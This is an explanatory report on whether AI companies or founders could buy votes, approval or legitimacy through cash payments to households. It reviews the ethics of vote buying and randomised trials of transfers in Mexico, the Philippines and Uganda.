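# Could AI wealth buy democratic consent through cash transfers?

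## What buying consent with cash would mean

A cash transfer is money that a government, company or donor gives to people or households without getting a good or service in return. Governments use cash transfers mostly to reduce poverty. By 2014, more than 50 countries had programmes that paid poor families on conditions such as sending their children to school, according to *How incumbent politicians respond to the enactment of a programmatic policy* (Catalinac and Muraoka, 2023). Political scientists became interested in these programmes because a family that gets money from the state may think better of the politicians in charge and may vote for them.

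That research now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), which has made a few companies and their founders very rich. Some of them already talk about sharing the proceeds. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* describes Elon Musk's call for "universal HIGH INCOME" cheques from the federal government. It also describes an April 2026 proposal by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for a public wealth fund, a pool of investments held by the state for its citizens. Fear of a backlash is part of the motive. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has urged other billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". Amodei was arguing for taxes, not gifts, but he presented redistribution partly as a way to keep the public from turning on the rich.

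Suppose a company or founder with an AI fortune offers money to every household in a country. What could the offer buy?

### Four things the money might buy

Consent here could mean a vote, approval, acquiescence or legitimacy. A vote is the narrowest of these, since it is one person's choice, on one day, for a candidate or on a ballot measure. Approval is a favourable answer in a survey, such as saying that the government is doing well, and the respondent gives up nothing by giving it. Acquiescence means that people stop objecting, as when residents who disliked a project no longer come to the hearing, sign the petition or sue. Legitimacy can mean that people believe a power is rightful, which is the descriptive sense, or that it really is rightful whatever people believe, which is the normative sense.

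One person can give some of these and withhold the rest. A tenant might take $1,000 from an AI company, tell a pollster that the company does good, and vote for the candidate who promises to break it up. Residents of a town might stop protesting a project that most of them still think is wrong, because they expect it to go ahead anyway and would rather have the money.

Buyers also differ in what they need. A developer who wants a building permit needs only the neighbours' acquiescence and a majority on the council. A president seeking re-election needs votes in particular places. A small group that meant to make a country's main decisions for decades would need people to keep obeying long after the payments had become routine, which requires something closer to descriptive legitimacy. Money probably cannot buy normative legitimacy at all, because on most accounts that depends on how a power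 acquired its authority and how it uses it, and a payment changes neither.

The research mostly measures votes and approval. Among the studies that Catalinac and Muraoka review, Imai and colleagues compared vote shares in Mexico's 2006 presidential election, Manacorda and colleagues asked Uruguayan households how satisfied they were with the government, and Pop-Eleches and Pop-Eleches asked Romanian families whether they would turn out and vote for the politician or party in office. Acquiescence is much harder to measure, because silence can come from contentment, resignation or fear. A finding that payments raised an incumbent's vote doesn't show whether anyone came to see the incumbent's power as more rightful.

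### Three routes from AI wealth to households

An AI-enriched actor is a person, company or government whose wealth or revenue comes largely from AI. The simplest option for a private actor of this kind is to pay people directly, as one data centre developer proposed to do in Pennsylvania, at $10,000 a household. The recipients know who the giver is, and the giver decides whom to pay, how much, and when to stop. Since a company does not stand for election, it must want something other than votes for itself, such as a permit, a good name, or support for a friendly politician.

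A private actor can also fund a public programme and share the credit with the officials who run it. Whom recipients thank then depends largely on attribution, their belief about who is responsible for the payment. A founder who donates a billion dollars to a state fund can attach their name to the gift, which gives them a much stronger claim to gratitude than a founder who pays the same billion in tax, though the fund receives the same amount either way.

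In the remaining route, a government depends on AI for its revenue and pays its citizens out of it. Musk's federal cheques would come close to this if taxes on AI companies paid for them. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their people, because healthy and contented citizens work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work and AI companies supplied the vast majority of public revenue. Cash payments could then become a cheap way to keep the peace, on terms that the government sets and citizens have little power to negotiate.

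The strength of this argument depends on elections. People who live on a government payment can still vote for whoever promises a larger one, and politicians who need their votes have a reason to listen even if they do not need their taxes. 80,000 Hours accepts that elections might continue, but suggests that very fast change could leave them with little influence and that lobbying and misinformation could distort them further. No country has reached the degree of automation this argument assumes, so it gives a reason to care about the terms of a future payment but no evidence about how voters respond to one.

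Campaign spending differs from all three routes because it pays for advertising and organisation and gives voters no money. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI-focused super PACs (groups that may spend without limit on campaigning but may not give to candidates) spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, and the largest industry-funded network lost its biggest general-election bet, a Senate race in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Groups that want stricter AI rules did better, but they had also spent more, $44.4 million against $27.9 million, by the slightly lower count in *The AI factions* (Gage 2026). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. If so, the result is poor evidence about money in politics generally,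 and even poorer evidence about cash paid to voters.

### Fixed rules, discretion and patronage

A programmatic cash transfer follows public rules, in practice as well as on paper, so officials don't choose who receives it. Catalinac and Muraoka, who use Stokes and colleagues' definition, give the example of Progresa, which Mexico introduced in 1997. It paid low-income households that met objective criteria and sent their children to school and to health check-ups, regardless of how they voted.

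A discretionary transfer is one where a politician or donor can choose the recipients, the size or the timing. A standard example is a grant that a minister steers towards towns in a marginal district, which political scientists call pork-barrel spending. Each resident benefits whether or not they vote for the minister's party.

Patronage ties the benefit to political support. For example, a party agent might bring a family money every month, then stop after seeing them at an opposition rally. An ongoing exchange of this kind between a patron and dependent voters is usually called clientelism. Vote buying is narrower: someone gives a person money or goods in return for voting a certain way, turning out or staying home.

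A payment made under a published formula is not programmatic if the payer can rewrite the formula next year. A founder who promises equal sums to everybody normally keeps the power to change or end the promise. A government payment of fixed size to a fixed list of people is still discretionary in its timing if a president can have it sent out the week before an election.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a payment

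People who receive transfers are usually poorer than people who do not, or live where the governing party is stronger, so comparing how the two groups vote would mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the money. Researchers therefore look for cases in which transfers were assigned randomly or almost randomly.

In a randomised trial, a lottery determines who gets the cash. Uganda's Youth Opportunities Program used one to award grants to groups of poor and unemployed young adults who wanted to take up a trade. Blattman and colleagues surveyed winners and losers four years after the programme began. If enough people enter the lottery, winners and losers will be alike on average in everything but the grant, so a clear difference in their later political views very probably comes from the grant.

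A natural experiment relies on a rule or an accident, outside the researcher's control, that sorted people in a way close to chance. An eligibility cut-off is one such rule. Uruguay's anti-poverty programme gave benefits to households whose score fell below a threshold. Households just below the threshold were nearly the same as those just above it, except that they got the money. Manacorda and colleagues surveyed households on both sides, looking for a sudden change in satisfaction with the government at the threshold. This method measures only the response of households near the threshold, and the poorest families, far below it, may react differently.

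All of these designs need a comparison group of people who did not receive the payment. A payment to all residents leaves no such group within the country, so evidence on the effects of a universal AI payment has to come largely from targeted programmes or from comparisons with other places.

The effect of a transfer on votes is also hard to isolate because politicians may adjust other spending in response. Catalinac and Muraoka compared Japanese municipalities that qualify for a snow subsidy under fixed rules with otherwise similar ones that do not. Support for the incumbent was statistically indistinguishable between the two groups, but the subsidised municipalities also received more discretionary money. Politicians had apparently moved other funds in response to the subsidy, so the difference in votes reflects both. Catalinac and Muraoka think such responses probably explain why more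 than 50 studies of programmatic transfers and voting have reached conflicting results. One Japanese subsidy cannot establish that for the other countries, but it does show that even a payment with strict rules can lead to discretionary spending.

### What the payments would cost

The United States has about 340 million residents, so a single payment of $1,000 to each would cost $340 billion. The table compares some sums from the AI industry with that population.

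| Sum | Amount | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 payment to everyone | $340 billion | $1,000 |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $50 |
| Anthropic's available funds, including a credit line, end of September 2026 | $146.6 billion | about $430 |
| Money raised in Anthropic's share offering, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | about $240 |
| Anthropic staff's options and share awards at the offer price | close to $250 billion | about $700 |
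| AI campaign groups' spending in the 2026 midterms | $79 million | 23 cents |

The figures for revenue and available funds come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and they overstate what the company could give away. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). That $70 billion would absorb most of what the share offering raised. Still, the total commitments are more than two and a half times the cost of a national payment of $1,000. An AI company can promise sums that large when investors expect a return, but a gift to households would offer investors no return they could count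 on.

Most of the personal wealth consists of shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that the offering made nearly all of the company's roughly 5,300 employees millionaires on paper. Staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). Even without such limits, selling the whole $250 billion at once would push the share price down, and a founder who sells also gives up control. The rich can partly avoid these problems by borrowing against their shares or handing over the shares themselves, but a yearly payment to a whole country would still not be easy for one company or one founder. A government is much better placed to attempt it because it can tax the entire industry and also borrow.

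A private actor could afford to pay everyone in a congressional district or a small town many years before it could afford to pay a nation. A district has about 780,000 residents, so giving each of them $1,000 would cost about $780 million, under 5% of Anthropic's revenue for a single quarter. Giving $10,000 to each household in a town of 1,000 households would cost $10 million. AI campaign groups spent enough on the midterms to cover nearly eight such towns. Permits, council seats and close elections depend on places of about this size.

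## Why a payment might win support, and whether such support is consent

A payment can win support through at least five mechanisms. They differ in who would gain from the money, how long the gain would last, and how close the support comes to consent.

### Five mechanisms

Pocketbook voting is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions. A household receives $100 a month, lives better, and votes for the incumbents as a result. If this is the only mechanism, support should rise with the size of the payment relative to the household's income, and fall back soon after the payments stop.

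Voters may also learn from a payment which groups a party favours. Candidates can promise anything to anyone, so a payment is better evidence than a promise. Suppose a family guesses that a new government will pay it $40 a month, and gives this guess half the weight it would give to an actual payment. The government then pays it $100. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the family now expects (0.5 × 40 + 100) / 1.5 = $80. A similar family gets nothing and expects (0.5 × 40 + 0) / 1.5, or about $13. The programme then ends, and for one period neither family receives anything. The first family's expectation drops to (20 + 100 + 0) / 2.5 = $48 and the second's to (20 + 0 + 0) / 2.5 = $8. The gap between them has narrowed from $67 to $40, but the first family still has more reason to support the government. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2009),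 in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, used a model of this kind to explain why support in Uruguay outlasted the payments.

Voters learn this way only if they don't fully know the rules. Two households just either side of an eligibility cut-off would expect the same future treatment if both knew the formula. In a model by Drazen and Eslava, which Manacorda and colleagues adapted, a group can sensibly reward a politician who pays it shortly before an election, even when its members see that every politician has a motive to do so. The politician's choice to pay that group still reveals something about the politician's preferences.

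Reciprocity means that recipients feel a duty to return a past favour, even if they expect no more money and nobody can make them repay it. If this explains their support, their gratitude should go to whoever seems to have meant well, and it should fade over time. In surveys, slowly fading gratitude looks much like learning, and Manacorda and colleagues could not tell the two apart.

A payment can also mobilise people who already preferred the giver but would otherwise have stayed at home. This changes nobody's mind, so turnout should rise while the opposition keeps its votes. Compulsory voting leaves little room for this effect. In Uruguay, where voting is compulsory, over 90% of the surveyed households said they had voted in the previous national election.

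The last mechanism is a mistake by voters. Money puts them in a good mood, and they credit whoever governs for it, even if somebody else sent the money. Manacorda and colleagues cite evidence of misplaced blame, with voters punishing incumbents for natural disasters and even for shark attacks. It is reasonable to guess that voters misplace credit too, but it is only a guess. If they do, a cheque from an AI company could help a mayor who had nothing to do with it.

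### What it costs to win a voter

A simple model shows which voters are cheapest to win. Let *u* be the gain in wellbeing that a voter gets from the payment, *c* the share of the credit that the voter gives to the giver, and *d* the voter's prior dislike of the giver, measured on the same scale as *u*. The voter backs the giver if

*c* × *u* > *d*

An extra dollar matters less to people who have more money. Economists often express the value of a payment to its recipient as a logarithm, *u* = ln(1 + payment / income). On that formula, $1,000 is worth 0.095 to someone with an income of $10,000 and 0.005 to someone with $200,000, about a nineteenth as much. The table gives the approximate payment needed to win over each of four voters. A dislike of 0.05 describes someone close to undecided, and 0.30 a firm opponent.

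| Voter | Giver gets all the credit | Giver gets half the credit | Giver gets no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, nearly undecided | $510 | $1,050 | No sum is enough |
| Poor, firmly opposed | $3,500 | $8,200 | No sum is enough |
| Rich, nearly undecided | $10,300 | $21,000 | No sum is enough |
| Rich, firmly opposed | $70,000 | $164,000 | No sum is enough |

If the giver loses half the credit for a payment, the price of winning the same support more than doubles. If it gets no credit, *c* is zero and a payment of any size has no effect. The exception is support that comes from misplaced good mood, which doesn't require people to know who paid them but may benefit someone other than the giver.

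In practice a giver cannot know how much each person dislikes them and has to think in probabilities. Suppose dislike is spread evenly across a group, from −0.5 (very fond of the giver) to 0.5 (very hostile), so that half the group would back the giver anyway. If the giver pays everyone $1,000 and gets full credit for it, the payment wins over the people whose dislike is between zero and the payment's value to them. They make up 9.5% of a poor group and 0.5% of a rich one. Each vote gained costs about $10,500 among the poor and $200,500 among the rich, because most of the money goes to people whose vote it does not change. Each vote would cost even more in a polarised electorate, where few people are near zero.

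The evidence for these predictions is weaker than the arithmetic. Manacorda and colleagues found larger effects among poorer and more moderate households in one Uruguayan survey, but the pattern did not hold in the next. The model also leaves out votes that a payment loses. Better-off people may resent paying the tax, and households that narrowly miss qualifying may resent being left out. A founder who pays from a private fortune avoids the first problem but not the second.

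### Promises that neither side can enforce

Suppose a founder gives a voter $1,000 in return for a vote. The ballot is secret, so the voter can choose anyone without the founder finding out. A voter who cares only about the money and the election result will take the $1,000 and vote as before. The payment therefore works only if voters have their own reason to keep the bargain, such as gratitude or the hope of more money. Telling voters they can ignore the bargain may not be enough to undo it. In the Philippine trial described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Campaigns Against Vote-Selling in the Philippines*, telling voters that they could take the money and still follow their conscience did not reduce vote-selling.

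The voter has the opposite problem if the money is due later. Suppose residents approve a company's project in return for $1,000 each a year. Once the project is built, further payments gain the company little. Unless a contract binds it or it needs the residents' approval again, it has a reason to stop paying.

Paying before the vote protects the voter from a broken promise, but it increases the risk that the voter will take the money and vote for someone else. Hanusch and Keefer (2013) argue that politicians rely more on early payments when fewer people believe their promises, and that they aim the money at the people who don't believe them. According to Brooks's *Vote Buying and Tax-Cut Promises*, some vote buyers split the risk by handing over half a banknote or one shoe of a pair, and delivering the other half only if their candidate wins. This gives the voter a reason to want that candidate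 to win, although the buyer still cannot check the vote.

### The argument that a bought vote is not consent

Three campers have materials to make either fishing rods or bows and arrows, and they agree to settle the choice by majority vote. Two of them prefer rods. The third wants bows and pays one of the others a small sum to switch, so bows win by two to one. Lippert-Rasmussen (2022), in *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, uses this story to argue that the outvoted camper has no duty to accept the result. Put in terms of consent, the reasoning runs as follows:

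1. A vote expresses agreement to a decision only if it reflects how the voter ranks the possible decisions.
2. People who sell their votes act on a ranking of their own options, such as "vote for bows and get paid" or "vote for rods and get nothing".
3. The two rankings can differ. The camper who sold would still rather have rods.
4. So a sold vote need not express agreement to the decision it helps to bring about.
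5. The losers of a vote have a duty to accept the result only if the procedure treated everyone's view of the decision as equal. The buyer treated the seller's view as an obstacle to pay off.
6. So a majority made up with sold votes does not bind the people it defeated.

People often consent to things for money. A worker who would rather stay at home still consents to the job. But the wage buys only the worker's own time, whereas a sold vote helps impose a decision on other people. Although the seller has consented to the sale, he or she cannot consent on behalf of the people who lost the vote.

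The claim that a vote must reflect the voter's ranking of the decisions is harder to defend. Some people vote to please a friend or a spouse, and nobody thinks this frees the losers from having to accept the result. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that such votes share the flaw, but replies that payments are far easier to ban than the wish to please. That explains why the law treats the two differently, but not why votes cast to please someone bind the losers while paid votes don't. It is easier to accept that a majority's claim on everyone else gets weaker as the share of its votes that someone paid for grows.

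Lippert-Rasmussen grants that vote sales might be acceptable if everybody agreed in advance to allow them, but points out that the agreement itself would have to come from votes that nobody had bought. He also concedes that he has little to say to a reader who sees nothing wrong in the camping story. He is trying to explain why vote buying is wrong, not to prove that it is.

The argument does not apply to much selfish voting. People who back a party because it pays them, or because they have learned that it will, do prefer to have that party in power. Nor does the argument apply to paying people only to turn out, since they still choose freely how to vote. Gratitude is more troubling, because voters who prefer the rival but back the giver out of obligation vote against their own preference, as the paid camper did. A good mood attributed to the wrong cause produces a sincere preference based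 on an error.

### Should people be free to sell their votes?

In 2020, 91.7% of countries banned vote buying, according to International IDEA's *Vote Buying*. It is illegal in every US state and in US federal elections, but Hasen (2000), in *Vote Buying*, examined three arguments for the ban and found them more open to dispute than its popularity suggests. The equality argument is that poor people have more reason to sell their votes and rich people have more money to buy them, so policy would tilt towards the rich. The efficiency argument is that buyers spend money to win power for themselves, which leaves society as a whole worse off. The inalienability argument is that a vote is not the kind of thing its holder may sell.

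The philosopher Christopher Freiman defended legal vote sales in a 2014 article, which he summarised in *Vote Markets*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He gives four reasons. First, buyer and seller both expect to gain, or they would not trade. Second, the state already lets people use their votes foolishly or selfishly, so it should let them sell their votes too. Third, a market would reflect how strongly people feel. If 51% slightly prefer one candidate and 49% strongly prefer the other, the 49% could buy enough votes to win. Fourth, candidates already use subsidies to win votes, so it is odd to forbid them to offer the same sum in cash.

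Economic theory gives little support to the argument about strength of feeling. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, modelled a market in which voters trade votes before a decision between two options. Whenever votes were traded, one person ended up controlling the result, and voters as a group could be worse off than under ordinary majority rule. Casella and Turban, in *Democracy undone*, found that only the voter who feels most strongly on each side buys votes, and that each tries to get enough to control a majority alone. The market therefore reflects how strongly those two people feel, rather than how strongly the 49% feel.

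Freiman answers the equality objection by arguing that money already distorts elections through advertising and donations, and that the state could cap spending on votes as it caps other spending. Archer and Wilson (2014) object in *Against Vote Markets* that the poor would still have more reason to sell, even if the government gave every citizen the same sum to spend on votes. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor proposed stricter rules, which Archer, Engelen and Ivanković (2017) examine in *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth*. Prices would rise with the seller's wealth, so a person with $10,000 might sell for $1 and a person with $100 million for $10,000. Buyers would also have to purchase votes in packages that matched the population, such as three from poor voters, six from the middle class and one from the rich. The rich could still afford the most packages. Archer and colleagues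 conclude that rules strict enough to prevent domination by the rich would also remove most of the benefits claimed for the market.

That is a strong reply to Freiman's first three reasons. It does not touch the fourth, the comparison with benefits that politicians already promise.

### A promised tax cut and a private cheque

Brooks argues that promising tax cuts is a form of vote buying and can be just as wrong as paying voters privately, because both use money to sway voters. He thinks the law should ban only private payments because only that ban is enforceable. Officials can trace cash given to particular supporters before an election, but they cannot police the motives of people who vote for lower taxes.

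In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), the US Supreme Court distinguished a candidate's public promise of a benefit from an illegal attempt to buy votes. Carl Brown, a candidate for county commissioner in Kentucky, had promised on television to cut the commissioners' salaries by $3,000 a year. He withdrew the promise when he learned that it might be illegal, and won. A state court overturned his victory, reasoning that lower salaries meant lower taxes, so he had tried to buy votes by offering each voter a gain. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because Brown had made the offer in public, where his opponent could attack it, and the money would come from public funds rather than his own pocket. The benefit would also reach people who voted against him, and officials would have to approve it through the normal government process. The Washington Post's *Yes, Vote-Buying Is Illegal. But Why?* (2021)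 includes the legal scholar Pamela Karlan's summary that candidates may buy votes wholesale but not retail.

The camping story helps show why this is about more than enforcement. A tax cut is part of what the election decides, so even a selfish vote for it expresses a view about that decision. A private cheque isn't part of the decision, and its recipient may hope the other side wins. An AI founder's gift to every resident falls between these two cases.

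| | Promised tax cut | Private cheque for a vote | Founder's gift to all residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive it? | Everyone the tax law covers, opponents included | People who agree to sell | Everyone the founder chooses to include |
| Does it depend on the vote? | On the majority's vote, not on any one person's | On the individual's vote, though the buyer cannot check it | No, unless the founder adds a condition |
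| Who answers for it? | Elected officials | The buyer, usually in secret | The founder, whom nobody can vote out |
| Who can revoke it? | A later legislature, in public | The buyer, until the money changes hands | The founder, at any time |

Like the tax cut, the gift reaches opponents as well as supporters, but one person controls it, as with the private cheque. Hasen warns against condemning a practice merely because it looks like vote buying. His equality argument still matters here, because a founder who can end the payments has power over the households that need them, even without asking for a vote.

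The case is harder when the payment depends on the result of the vote. Suppose a company offers every resident $1,000 if a ballot measure approving its project passes. The payment is part of the outcome, so a resident who votes yes for the money sincerely prefers the project with the payment to no project. By the test in the camping story, that vote does express agreement. The offer may still be unfair to those who lose the vote. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that campers might fairly bid for the outcomes they want if each had the same sum to spend, but opponents of a data centre can rarely match its developer's offer. The agreement also covers only the terms on which people voted, so it would not cover a project that continued after the company stopped the payments.

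## Randomised trials of government transfers

Officials in Mexico, the Philippines and Uganda have used lotteries to decide which people or places would get a new cash benefit, so that they could measure its effect on poverty, schooling or work. Elections followed within a few years, so researchers could also compare how the winners and losers of each lottery voted. Another trial in Mexico assigned health insurance by lottery and allowed the same comparison.

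A trial's 95% range is, roughly, the set of effects that fit its data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, the trial has not shown that the payment had an effect.

### Mexico: fifteen extra months of Progresa

Progresa paid poor rural households about $35 a month on average, roughly a quarter of their income. A new federal agency ran the programme without going through governors or mayors. Budget rules barred the programme from expanding in the six months before an election, and from 1998 its printed materials included a statement that benefits did not depend on how recipients voted.

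For the evaluation, the government randomly chose 320 villages to start receiving payments in September 1998 and made 186 others wait until January 2000. By the presidential election in July 2000, the first group had been paid for 21 months and the second for six. The trial therefore measured the effect of 15 extra months of payments, not the effect of payments compared with none.

Mexico reports votes by precinct, and precincts in this sample contained six villages on average. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (De La O, 2013) compared 417 precincts by whether their trial village had started early or late. It measured turnout and each party's votes as shares of all adults, not of votes cast.

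| Share of all adults who | Effect of an early start, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Voted | +5.3 | −0.6 to 11.2 |
| Voted for the PRI, the governing party | +3.7 | 0.8 to 6.6 |
| Voted for the PAN, the right-wing opposition | +0.7 | −1.7 to 3.1 |
| Voted for the PRD, the left-wing opposition | +0.2 | −2.5 to 2.9 |

These figures understate the effect on recipients, because many households in the "late" precincts lived in other villages that had joined early. De La O estimated that the gap in PRI support between a precinct where all recipients had started early and one where none had would have been 10.8 points. The PRI still lost the presidency by just over six points.

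Because the opposition's vote shares did not fall, De La O concluded that Progresa had mobilised people who already leaned towards the government rather than converted its opponents. But the ranges do not rule out some conversion, since the PAN could have lost up to 1.7 points, or the PRD up to 2.5, without the trial detecting it.

De La O thinks it unlikely that recipients voted for the PRI because they feared losing the money, since both groups had payments to lose by the election. It also seems unlikely that the party threatened only the early villages, because the trial covered about 0.5% of the country's villages and parties sent similar numbers of observers to polling stations in both groups. She suggests instead that people came to value the programme more over time, and that the government had longer to claim credit for it.

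### Why a reanalysis found no effect

Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, studied the same trial and concluded that Progresa had no effect on support for the incumbent. They corrected the population figures, changed the statistical comparison and used official measures of turnout and party support.

De La O needed to know how many adults lived in each precinct. The electoral institute and the census office both list villages, but they share no code for them, so she matched the two lists by name. The offices sometimes use different names for one village, or one name for several villages. In a 2018 appendix, Imai and colleagues show that the matching had placed Ciudad Valles, a city of more than 100,000 people, in a precinct whose six actual villages had 97 inhabitants in total. When they located every village by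 its map coordinates instead, the total population figure changed for 71.3% of De La O's precincts.

Errors like these distort measured turnout. Suppose 600 of a precinct's 1,000 adults vote. If the population count leaves out a village with 300 adults, turnout appears to be 86% instead of 60%. De La O had checked the trial villages against a map and found only 27 of the 506 in a different precinct, but that check did not cover the other villages counted in each precinct's population. Only 337 of her 417 precincts appear in the corrected sample of 410.

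The result was fragile even without new data. The early group included several precincts with extreme figures for population and past votes, which could pull its average up or down. When Imai and colleagues kept De La O's figures but compared only precincts that were similar in these respects, the effect on turnout fell from 5.3 points to 2.2 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They had already reported in a 2016 draft that the main results disappeared after they corrected an error in two observations, or after they replaced what they called "highly unconventional data analysis procedures".

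Part of the disagreement is about whom to count when measuring turnout. Official turnout is the share of registered voters who vote. De La O had reason to use the share of all adults instead, because Progresa asked women for identification when they enrolled, and the most common identity card came from the electoral institute. If the programme led more women to register and then vote, turnout among all adults would rise, but turnout among registered voters might not. A party's share of the votes cast would hardly change either. On De La O's estimates, the PRI's share would have risen only from about 64.1% to 64.5%, because the party's votes and the total grew together. The party's extra votes would then be due partly to the identification requirement and partly to gratitude.

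Baranovsky, Liaqat and Xu, in *Conditional Cash Transfers and Electoral Behavior*, found that De La O's results lost their statistical significance without certain outliers. When they allowed the effect to vary between precincts, they found that the PRI gained in the poorest precincts and in those with high voter registration, but by taking votes from the opposition rather than by mobilising voters. Niño-Zarazúa and Filipovich, in *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, studied the programme over a longer period and found no effect in the 2000 and 2012 elections and a negative effect in 2006. De La O does not seem to have published a reply to her critics.

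The corrected population figures are better than the original ones, and the 3.7-point gain depends so much on a few precincts that it is weak evidence of an effect. But finding no difference between 21 months and six months of payments is also weak evidence that cash has no effect, because six months may have been enough to win all the support the money could win.

### Health insurance before a very close election

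Imai and colleagues also ran their own trial, on a Mexican public health insurance programme called Seguro Popular. They sorted 148 local health areas into 74 similar pairs, and in 2005 a lottery picked one area in each pair for a drive to enrol residents. The PAN, which by then held the presidency, stood to gain in the July 2006 presidential election if voters were grateful.

The enrolment drive does not seem to have increased support for the PAN. In one version of the analysis, which covers 129 areas, the party's share of the votes cast was 0.9 percentage points lower in areas with the drive (95% range −5.2 to 3.4). Turnout among registered voters was also 0.9 points lower (−4.0 to 2.1). In a survey of 32,515 residents, those in areas with the drive were no more likely to think that the country was doing better economically, politically or socially than five years earlier.

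Imai and colleagues see no reason for voters to reward a party in such a case, because fixed rules decided who qualified and all the major parties had supported the law. If they are right, a payment with fixed rules and cross-party backing would win little support for whoever holds office when it arrives. Insurance differs from cash, however, because a family that stays healthy may barely notice its cover but would easily notice a monthly payment.

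The trial was also too small to show whether the transfers changed the result of that election. The PAN's candidate won by half a percentage point, and the trial could not rule out an effect several times as large. Measured against all eligible voters, as De La O would have done, the range of effects it could not rule out runs from −4.1 to 3.7 points, and the gain she reported is only just outside that range. Evidence pooled from many studies is more favourable to incumbents. A 2021 analysis by Araújo, summarised in Economy of Francesco's *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*, found generally positive effects on their vote share.

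### The Philippines: 26 points, from nine municipalities

The largest effect in any of these trials benefited politicians who had nothing to do with the payments. The Philippines' national Pantawid Pamilyang Pilipino Program pays poor families whose children attend school and health check-ups. A family with three eligible children could get 15,000 pesos a year, or about $350. Payments averaged roughly 24% of a recipient household's income. The national government chose the families and paid them through bank accounts, and mayors had no say.

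Labonne (2012), in *The local electoral impacts of conditional cash transfers*, used the programme's rollout to study the mayoral elections of May 2010. The evaluation covered 19 poor municipalities in four provinces. The evaluators picked eight of them at random, where only half the villages got the programme in 2009. Every village got it in the other eleven. Labonne had election results for nine of those eleven, which left 17 municipalities.

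He then split the sample by political competition, calling a municipality dynastic if one family had won at least five of the six mayoral elections between 1992 and 2007.

| Municipalities | Full coverage | Half coverage | Difference in the incumbent's vote share, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 8 | +9.4 | −27 to 46 |
| Non-dynastic | 5 | 4 | +26.3 | 0 to 53 |
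| Dynastic | 4 | 4 | −10.9 | −41 to 19 |

The 26-point figure compares five competitive municipalities where every village had the programme with four where half the villages did. It is not a comparison between villages with and without the programme. The journal version, Labonne (2013), reports the same figure for the same comparison.

Because the sample was so small, Labonne used stricter tests than usual and repeated the analysis leaving out each municipality in turn. The estimate for competitive places stayed positive every time. However, the range is so wide that the true effect could be anywhere from a couple of points to fifty, and the result appears only after he divides 17 municipalities into two groups. Incumbents probably gained in competitive places, but the 26-point estimate is not very reliable.

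Within the eight half-covered municipalities, Labonne also compared 65 villages that had the programme with 65 that did not. The incumbent's vote share differed by about 0.6 points, and he could rule out a gain of more than 3.6 points. He attributes this to mayors moving their own budgets towards the villages that had missed out, much as politicians in Japan shifted discretionary money in response to the snow subsidy. He had no record of where the mayors spent their money, but the gap between the two groups of villages was smaller where the municipality had more to spend per resident. This indirect evidence weakened when he allowed for the share of households that qualified. Residents of villages without the programme also expected to join it soon, and may have given the mayor credit in advance.

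Several mayors sought that credit before the election by claiming that they had brought the programme to their town. One told recipients that the payments would stop if he lost, and a member of the project's staff who tried to correct him received death threats. The national government later banned local officials from putting their names and photographs on materials with the programme's logo. Fixed rules and direct bank payments had kept the mayors from choosing which families received money, but had not stopped voters from believing that a mayor was responsible.

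### Uganda: better-off recipients and a small shift to the opposition

Uganda's Youth Opportunities Program, which helped groups of young adults take up a trade, gave each group one large payment and had no further involvement. The government randomly selected 265 groups for funding from 535 eligible proposals in the country's poor north. The average grant was $382 per member, about a year's income, and most of the money reached the groups between July and September 2008.

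Four years later the winners earned 38% more than the losers and worked 17% more hours. They therefore had good reason to be grateful to President Yoweri Museveni, whose party had governed for more than two decades. Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2017), in *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?*, expected to find that gratitude. In 2012 their team asked 1,868 applicants how they had voted in the 2011 elections and what they thought of the parties.

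| What applicants reported | Without a grant | Effect of winning a grant, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted in the presidential election | 91% | 0 | −2.7 to 2.7 |
| Voted for or supported Museveni | 88% | −4 | −7.5 to −0.5 |
| Voted for or supported the opposition | 12% | +4 | 0.5 to 7.5 |
| Worked to get the opposition elected | 4% | +3 | 0.8 to 5.2 |
| Like the ruling party | 81% | −2 | −5.9 to 1.9 |
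| Voted for or supported the ruling party's sitting district councillor | 65% | −12.5 | −20.7 to −4.3 |

The last row covers only the 601 respondents whose councillor belonged to the ruling party and stood for re-election. "Worked to get the opposition elected" mostly means informal efforts, such as persuading friends and relatives.

The trial gives good evidence that the grants did not win President Museveni many votes, since the estimated range for their effect on his support lies entirely below zero. The evidence that they reduced his vote is weaker. Blattman and colleagues measured many political outcomes, some of which would look significant by chance, and the fall in his vote was no longer significant after they adjusted for this. Politics was not among the main outcomes they set out to study, and the results were sensitive to assumptions about applicants they could not find again.

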